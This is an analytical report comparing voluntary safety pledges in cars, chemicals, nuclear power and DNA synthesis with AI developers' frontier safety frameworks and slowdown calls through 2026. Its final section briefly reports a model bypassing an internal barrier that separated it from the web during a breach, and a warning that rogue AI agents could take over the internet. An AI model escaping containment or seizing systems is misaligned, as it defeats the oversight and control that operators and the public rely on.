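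The research organisation MITRE (2025) linked carmakers' data to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states and found that cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. Systems that also brake for pedestrians, which the pledge did not require, reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by only 9%.

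These percentages measure the effect of the brakes, not the pledge. Suppose 95% of new cars have the brakes and 80% would have had them without the pledge. The pledge then accounts for 15 of the 95 points, or about 16% of the crashes the brakes prevent in those cars. IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes by 2025, but nobody can observe how many cars would have had the brakes without it.

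In 2016 NHTSA expected the pledge to make automatic emergency brakes standard three years sooner than a rule could. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule adopted in May 2024, requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically for both vehicles and pedestrians. The rule is much stricter than the pledge because cars have to avoid the collision, not just slow down before it.

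On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. It explained in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that a safety group called the delay unnecessary. The pledge spread technology that some carmakers already sold, but even with a rule, it is taking much longer to get all of them to meet a standard that none can yet meet reliably.

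### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. By 2000 the industry had versions of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

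American chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could not restore its reputation on its own.

Every member of the association had to take part. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside check and had never expelled a member for falling short.

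King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the toxic emissions reports that American plants have had to file since 1987, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it is. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Big plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size and product would normally emit each year. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, then compared how quickly members and non-members improved their scores.

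Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small but statistically significant, at 0.045 per year on a scale where yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record at other times, the difference was no longer significant. That method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did.

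A second comparison used the percentage by which total emissions fell each year. Before 1990, the association's members and other firms improved at about the same rate. After 1990, non-members' yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. For individual plants, the increase was about 13 points at those owned by non-members and 6 at those owned by members. This gap is the stronger result because it stayed significant when each firm or plant was compared with its own past.

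The study makes it unlikely that the programme greatly reduced its members' emissions, which were the public's main worry. It does not prove that the programme made members worse. Members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, or may already have made the easy cuts. Toxic emissions also fell by nearly half across the industry, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the firms outside it.

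Free-riding is the most likely mechanism. Members benefited from the programme's reputation whether or not they spent money on pollution control, and outsiders could not easily tell which members were trying. Firms that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to be members. They had the most to gain from the shared reputation, although they could also have learned the most from other members.

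By 2002 the association had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report and credits the study with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. The estimates for 1990 to 1996 are therefore evidence about Responsible Care when it was a pledge without checks or penalties, not as it operates today.

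### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities' representatives told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that many of them had seen by April and May that they needed a way to "help each other focus on safety" (NRC transcript). In December, about nine months after the accident, the utilities founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

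INPO sends a team of about 20 people to inspect each site roughly every two years. The team includes permanent staff and people on loan from competing or neighbouring utilities, but never from the utility under inspection. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president privately reads out every plant's grade to the utilities' chief executives, and an executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot.

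The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over its members, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Members accept INPO's inspections partly because an accident at one plant threatens the whole industry. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of the institute, takes its title from this shared exposure. Chemical companies also had a shared reputation, but it did not get members of their industry program to improve faster than other firms.

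Insurance gave nuclear utilities another reason to stay in INPO and earn good ratings. The mutual company that insures their plants sees INPO's ratings and charges lower premiums for well-rated plants. No utility has left INPO, and one that did would have to show that it had equally good oversight and would risk losing its cover.

The regulator mattered most when a utility resisted. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty, but the owner's response did not satisfy the inspectors. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs. INPO had no power to close the plant itself, but it could report its findings to the NRC, which did.

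Safety records improved. In the 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. Later, the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns and produced about 91%, according to INPO's then chief executive, James Ellis, in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every nuclear utility belonged to it, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC was also changing its own rules and inspections. Utilities also had a commercial reason to reduce shutdowns, since a reactor that stops less often sells more electricity.

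The cost was small for companies of this size. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors, though utilities also had to pay for the repairs it recommended. The utilities lost little by sharing what they learned, because regulation limited competition between them. King and Lenox mention the limited competition, the small number of companies and the NRC's power to punish as reasons INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

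Peer inspection also displaced some public oversight. The NRC ran 10 special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar work. GAO found that over two years the NRC had also dropped about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry in private. But GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, the campaign group POGO accused the NRC of giving in to the industry.

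INPO now also monitors plants between inspections. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how INPO collects data on everything from single components to a month of power output, which lets a utility compare its reactors with the rest of the industry.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous virus or bacterium, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way of screening. Scientists had already rebuilt viruses from synthetic DNA, and the companies could see how somebody might misuse their product, though no disaster had prompted them to act. The US government issued voluntary guidance the next year.

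The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of world capacity. The rest belongs to companies that may not screen orders. Membership also doesn't guarantee effective screening. When Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, 36 shipped the DNA.

Screening DNA orders costs a company money on every order, and a specialist has to examine the suspicious ones. Suppose this adds 5 on average to an order that sells for 100. If the price falls to 50 and screening still costs 5, its share of the price rises from 5% to 10%. A rival that does not screen can then undercut the careful company by a larger percentage, and most customers, whose orders are harmless, get nothing for the higher price.

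The benefit of screening depends heavily on the companies that don't do it. If nine companies refuse a customer, the customer can still order from a tenth that doesn't screen. The nine have then paid for screening and lost the sale, and the public is hardly safer. Automatic brakes, by contrast, protect a car's owner whatever other carmakers do.

This is why some companies that screen have asked for a legal requirement. A law would add the same cost to every provider it covered, so none of them would lose customers to another by screening. It would also make their own screening more useful, because fewer providers would skip it. Companies in other countries could still undercut them unless the law also covered imports.

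The American government has so far relied on its purchasing power to promote the screening of synthetic DNA orders. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen. In May 2025, an executive order called for the framework to be revised or replaced within 90 days, so providers had to decide how much to invest in screening while the requirements were changing.

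### Comparing the four cases

| Industry | Companies | Who could see compliance | Cost to a company acting alone | Power behind the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 20 carmakers | The public, by maker, every year | Low, since buyers benefit | A regulator that could write a rule, and later did |
| Chemicals | 130 members in 1990 | Mainly the company itself | Chosen by each company | Almost none within the programme |
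| Nuclear power | 26 utilities in 2010 | Other utilities, the insurer and the regulator | Moderate, with little competition | A regulator that could close plants |
| Synthetic DNA | 5 founders | Mainly the company itself | Lost orders | Voluntary guidance, then conditions on federal buyers |

For the two measures that spread furthest, someone other than the company checked compliance and a regulator could step in. Publicity alone does not seem to explain their spread. INPO's grades are secret, and its officials told GAO that publishing them would make plants less candid. Chemical plants' emissions, by contrast, were public throughout the years that King and Lenox studied, but Responsible Care set no emissions limit for its members, so the figures did not show who had broken the pledge.

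Small numbers probably help, since 20 carmakers or 26 utilities can keep track of one another. The DNA consortium was even smaller when it began, but it could not protect its members from outside competitors, whereas the carmakers had almost the entire market. A pledge by five companies can therefore be weaker than one by 20 if customers can buy from companies that haven't signed it.

Four cases are too few to tell these causes apart. The industries with good monitoring also had a regulator that could step in, and their members kept much of the benefit of adopting. Any of these factors, or the combination, could explain their success. The braking pledge, for example, fits the theory of regulatory threat, but it also fits the simpler explanation that carmakers were installing a popular feature.

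### The pledges nobody studied

Researchers can only compare pledges that left a record. King and Lenox had plant-level emissions data from before and after the programme began, and they write that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". A pledge that companies quietly dropped may leave no figures, while the sponsors of a successful one have good reason to publish figures every year.

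This can make pledges look much more successful than they are. Suppose companies make 100 pledges and keep 20 of them. If researchers study 80% of the kept pledges and 10% of the broken ones, their sample will contain 16 kept pledges and 8 broken ones. Two thirds of the pledges in the sample were kept, compared with one fifth of all pledges.

The industries that make pledges are also unusual. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy. Three Mile Island and Bhopal gave companies a reason to act that an industry without a famous accident lacks. The cases are therefore more useful for learning what helped a programme succeed once it had started than for predicting how often companies will start one.

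### How far the cases apply to AI

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and one accident could ruin the reputation they share. INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other operators could also suit AI, where government finds it hard to hire experts. But American utilities hardly competed with one another, whereas an AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods might lose its lead. It would be more likely to accept inspectors who work for none of its competitors.

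The carmakers knew in 2016 what they had to install, and a short track test showed whether it worked. AI developers have tests for some dangerous capabilities, but no comparable test of whether a highly capable system will stay under human control. A pledge to adopt measures for keeping such a system under control would look more like Responsible Care, with each company deciding for itself what counted as enough.

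AI companies may also have less time to adopt a safety measure than these industries did. The carmakers took more than seven years to comply fully with their pledge, even though they started with a finished technology. AI developers release new models every few months, so a measure designed for today's systems could be out of date before the slowest company adopted it. The nuclear and chemical industries also acted only after an accident that the rest of the industry survived, but the AI industry might not survive an accident of the most serious kind.

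No company in these four industries chose to hold back its main product while rivals caught up on safety. Carmakers kept selling cars without the brakes until the deadline. DNA companies refuse a small number of orders, and Peach Bottom stopped producing electricity because the NRC ordered it to. The cases are therefore much better evidence about testing, reporting and safeguards than about restraint.

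## What AI developers promised, delayed and withdrew from 2023 to mid-2026

AI developers have left a fuller written record than most self-regulating industries. Many publish frontier safety frameworks, where they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger, and they usually date their revisions. These documents are better evidence of what developers promised than of what they did, but they show who moved first and which promises changed.

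### When each framework appeared

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR proposed the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023.

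| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies sign the White House commitments |
| September 2023 | Eight more sign, and Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first framework, and sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| Summer 2024 | Magic and Naver publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft |
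| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause about rivals |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind rewrites its own clause about rivals |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its commitment to pause |
| May 2026 | OpenAI explains how its practices fit new laws |

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

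Anthropic (2026) says its own example encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework four days before the Seoul summit, so the summit may explain the timing at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

The deadline probably explains why so many frameworks appeared in February 2025. Later developers could also copy from earlier ones, which made a framework easier to write. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in its second framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for which capabilities to track. But copying alone would have spread frameworks gradually, and six companies published theirs within days of the deadline. Similarly, the slowest carmakers met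 their pledge on automatic braking in its final year.

Some companies missed the deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society tracker that counted six companies as fully compliant with the Seoul commitments, four as partly compliant and six as falling short. By the end of 2025 four more companies had signed, and twelve of the twenty signatories had frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on devices. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the strongest Chinese developers, had not signed.

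### Whether companies kept the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each of the sixteen signatories on every item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

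The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 23% according to the paper's results or 17% according to its abstract. Eleven companies scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying rewards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

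Companies scored highest on helping people identify AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but eight of the sixteen made no models of this kind and automatically received full marks. The other eight averaged 84%. All sixteen reported what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this.

A company may have scored low because it didn't publish what it had done, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. This is especially plausible for the scores on protecting model weights. Theft of its weights would hurt a developer directly, so it has reason to protect them whatever its rivals do, and to keep its defences secret.

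The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The individual scores also support this. Six of the seven July signers were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Inflection is only one company, but its score shows that signing early did not guarantee a high score. The six Forum members were also among the largest developers, with more staff to do the work and write it up.

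Suppose the July signers would have satisfied 19 of the 30 items without any commitments, and the September signers 12. Signing would then have added fewer than two items in each group, and almost all of the gap between the groups would have existed anyway. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 or from comparable companies that never signed.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

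Companies could meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a framework, but some frameworks commit them to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

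A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. So uncertainty about which measures are possible can't fully explain the low scores. The gap was largest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the median was 20% and a company copying its peers could have scored 75%. Other industries have long appointed senior risk officers and internal auditors, and appointing them doesn't require a breakthrough in AI research.

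The scores measure only what a company has written down, and it may do more than that. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. But rivals see little more than the document, and if it says that a developer "may consider" pausing, they cannot predict whether it will.

Developers have also put off deciding what their strictest safeguards would be. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, for example by fully automating AI research, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, and in March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level in advance. Waiting is reasonable in that nobody knew what models of that strength would be like. But a developer that waits until its model is nearly finished will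 have to decide how much safety it needs just when a delay hurts it most.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that allows it to lower its own requirements for a dangerous kind of capability if a rival releases a model with that capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

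If every developer had this clause and followed it, the least careful one would set the minimum for the others. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8 and a rival releases a similar model at 3. OpenAI could then drop to slightly above 3, but no further unless the rival did too. The clause alone therefore wouldn't reduce safeguards to zero.

The condition about overall risk also allows small increases to compound. If four developers in turn each raise the total risk by 5% and decide that the increase is not meaningful, the total would be 22% higher. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

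Google DeepMind had made a broader reservation two months earlier, writing in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company described securing model weights as "a collective-action problem", because one company's protection achieves much less if others do not match it. The public does benefit less if a thief can steal an equally capable model elsewhere, but the company still protects its own property.

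The sentence is missing from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, but the company still considers rivals when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It considers the added risk from releasing a model "likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Security can also count as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Both provisions remain in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

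Some revisions weakened frameworks, but others strengthened them. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. In April 2026 Google DeepMind also introduced lower thresholds, which bring some models under its process earlier.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In January 2026, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic spoke in support of a pause, provided that every competitor joined. That condition was far from being met, so neither company gave up anything by saying this.

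The exchange is also weak evidence of how the companies would act. Under the payoffs in the first table, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma gets 7 if it holds out while its rival adopts, and 5 if neither adopts. If the rival has the payoffs of the coordination game, the developer gains by persuading the rival that everyone will adopt, because the rival would then adopt too. A developer that planned to cheat could therefore make the same statement as a sincere one.

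About a month later, Anthropic withdrew a commitment that had applied whatever its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

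Its main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do collectively. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument assumes, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* does, that rivals would not respond to the pause.

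Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials ended, stronger models were available. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND found that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible".

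Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals pressed ahead, and that it had introduced its existing safeguards at reasonable cost. It could have kept the promise and made the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

In an appendix, Anthropic sets out what it will do in different competitive situations. The first two commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

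| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all close competitors contain the risk | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

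Under these commitments, Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is in a close race and at least one competitor is careless, or if it lacks strong evidence about a competitor's safeguards. These may well be the most likely situations.

The first commitment resembles a result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a leader can gain by slowing down until its rival catches up. The second makes sense in a coordination game, where adopting is worthwhile only if others adopt. Anthropic kept the appendix through the revisions that followed, including the July 2026 version (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4).

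Uncertainty about rivals keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but leaves Anthropic free to continue. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until it has confirmed that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors starts only once it has strong evidence that they are careful. However, Anthropic also promised to raise its standards to match better ones, whereas OpenAI's clause only allows it to lower its standards.

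### An honest condition or permission to weaken

On a favourable reading, these clauses describe how the companies would behave anyway. An unconditional promise helps nobody if the developer expects to break it under pressure. If the developer states its condition instead, rivals and governments learn what would have to change before it slowed down.

A condition can also discourage rivals from cutting corners. Suppose a rival gets 6 if both companies keep their safeguards, 7 while it alone drops them and 5 once both have dropped them, as in the prisoner's dilemma from the first table. If a model stays competitive for six months, the rival gains from dropping its safeguards only if the other company takes more than three months to respond. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first weakens the threat somewhat because confirmation takes time, but it also prevents a response to a false rumour.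 If the rival drops its safeguards anyway, carrying out the threat makes the public less safe.

To critics, a company that judges both its rivals' safeguards and its own can usually find a reason to relax. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them no longer give such promises any weight. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

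The timing of a smaller change also supports the critics. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating its next security standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. It said the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, not from a few employees stealing one. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it long before the standard took effect.

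*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the February 2026 revision, argues that people should judge changes on their merits instead of presuming that any change is bad. Its author would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if every revision were going to be presumed bad. Holding companies strictly to their word may lead them to promise less, which is a real drawback. But a rival deciding whether to reciprocate has little reason to rely on a promise that a developer can withdraw whenever keeping it becomes burdensome.

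Neither reading is fully convincing for all three companies. The collective action argument is sound for measures that achieve little unless everyone adopts them, such as a pause by a developer with close and careless rivals. It is much weaker for measures that reduce the risk from a developer's own models and require only a modest sacrifice. A clause that covers both kinds of measure gives the developer more freedom than the argument justifies.

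Outsiders could learn more from how companies use the clauses. A developer that sincerely wants everyone to be careful should tighten its safeguards when its rivals do, and should publish its evidence when it loosens them. OpenAI has promised to announce any such loosening. Google DeepMind considers rivals' safeguards as part of its ordinary release decisions, so outsiders may never know how much those safeguards affected a decision.

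### The biological safeguards of 2025

Several developers adopted safeguards against biological misuse of their AI models within months of each other. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against its use in making biological and other weapons of mass destruction. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. On 17 July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability and activated the safeguards its framework required. On 1 August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached an early warning threshold for the same kind of danger.

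Three dates picked at random from a two-year period would fall within about ten weeks of each other only 3% of the time, so the three companies' decisions were probably related.

The companies may have been reacting to one another. Anthropic counts it as a success of its policy that some companies have introduced classifiers similar to its own. A rival could learn from Anthropic's methods and, once Anthropic had shown that the safeguards were affordable, would find it harder to argue otherwise. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. In early 2025, before Anthropic's move, it had found that some of its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its April framework then required safeguards for any model that reached that point. Eight weeks would also have been a short time to design, build and test such a system from scratch.

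Similar capability thresholds explain the timing better. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. OpenAI's was a model that could meaningfully help novices with a basic relevant background, and Google DeepMind's was one that could significantly help people with few resources cause mass casualties. The companies' models were improving at a similar pace, so these thresholds would trigger safeguards at about the same time even if no company was watching the others.

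The thresholds still left room for judgement. Anthropic activated its safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold. A company that is unsure may well look at what its rivals have decided, since releasing a similar model unprotected would be embarrassing after a competitor had called the danger serious. Imitation had also helped to spread the frameworks that contained the thresholds, so rivals probably had more influence in 2023 and 2024, when the companies wrote their rules, than in the summer of 2025, when they applied them.

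Upcoming laws are a weaker explanation for the timing. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, which might have encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to act. But Anthropic acted more than two months earlier, and California did not pass its frontier AI law, SB 53, until September. Both sets of rules are also more specific about publishing a framework than about which biological safeguards to use.

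Law has had a clearer effect on the documents themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine makes a precise promise more valuable to the public but riskier for the company. A developer could respond by keeping its promises more carefully or by making vaguer ones.

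The biological safeguards were also easy to adopt. They block a narrow set of requests that few paying customers make, so a developer loses little business by adopting them when its competitors don't. None of the three companies had to withhold its model. A pause would cost a developer much more, so its willingness to add a filter is weak evidence that it would accept a pause.

The filters also work only while the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them. Developers of open models therefore need other methods, such as removing cyberattack material from training, as Moonshot later did. The three companies could protect their own models without waiting for anyone, but they could not stop an attacker from using an equally capable open model that lacked such protection.

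## The slowdown calls of September 2026

By mid-2026 the leading AI developers had adopted safeguards that put little burden on them and weakened several promises that might have slowed them down. In July, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the acceleration they expect once AI does AI research. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

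By 19 September, 1,386 people had signed, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Public signals play a similar role in the theory of global games.

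### Nine hours on 12 September

Two events then added to the pressure. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed an internal barrier separating it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). With midterm elections seven weeks away, legislators begged the Speaker to keep the House in session and act.

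*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports when four leaders then called for a slower pace, all on Saturday 12 September. The last column adds details from the following days.

| Eastern time | Leader | Statement | Conditions and later details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A 3,800-word essay calling for companies to pace the development of the most advanced models | The US lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down |
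| 11:00 | Elon Musk, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | "Dario is right" | Proposed that rivals, including Chinese companies, test one another's models |
| 12:30 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | Would welcome federal safety standards, but OpenAI need not wait for them |
| 19:00 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the essay's direction correct | "The details need working through" |

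Amodei warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. His essay proposes outside evaluators inside every leading company, common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which democratic governments would help coordinate. Agreements with authoritarian governments would come in steps, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes. Amodei thought the most feasible step was a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, while tests before release would be harder to agree on and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

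The condition about China limits how much American companies can slow down, and for how long. Suppose they are six months ahead, and Chinese companies keep working at full speed. If the American companies worked at half speed, they would lose half a month of their lead every month and use it up in a year. At 80% of full speed, the lead would last two and a half years. Anthropic's February commitment to delay only until it loses its own lead sets the same kind of limit.

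The other three leaders endorsed the idea of slowing down more than any specific plan for doing so. Berkowitz noted that they had not yet shown that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

### What the companies changed

The most concrete promise was to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too. Evaluators inside a company could tell its rivals whether it was keeping a promise to slow down, though their presence wouldn't itself slow the company. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested embedding evaluators for this reason.

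OpenAI also put off going public. Altman told *Fortune* that it would not do so in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. The reason is plausible, since public shareholders might object to costly delays. But Altman gave the interview on Friday 11 September, so the decision can't have been a response to Amodei's essay, which came out the next day. Postponing a share sale also doesn't slow research, unless the company needed the money to pay for it. Anthropic, meanwhile, continued towards its own offering.

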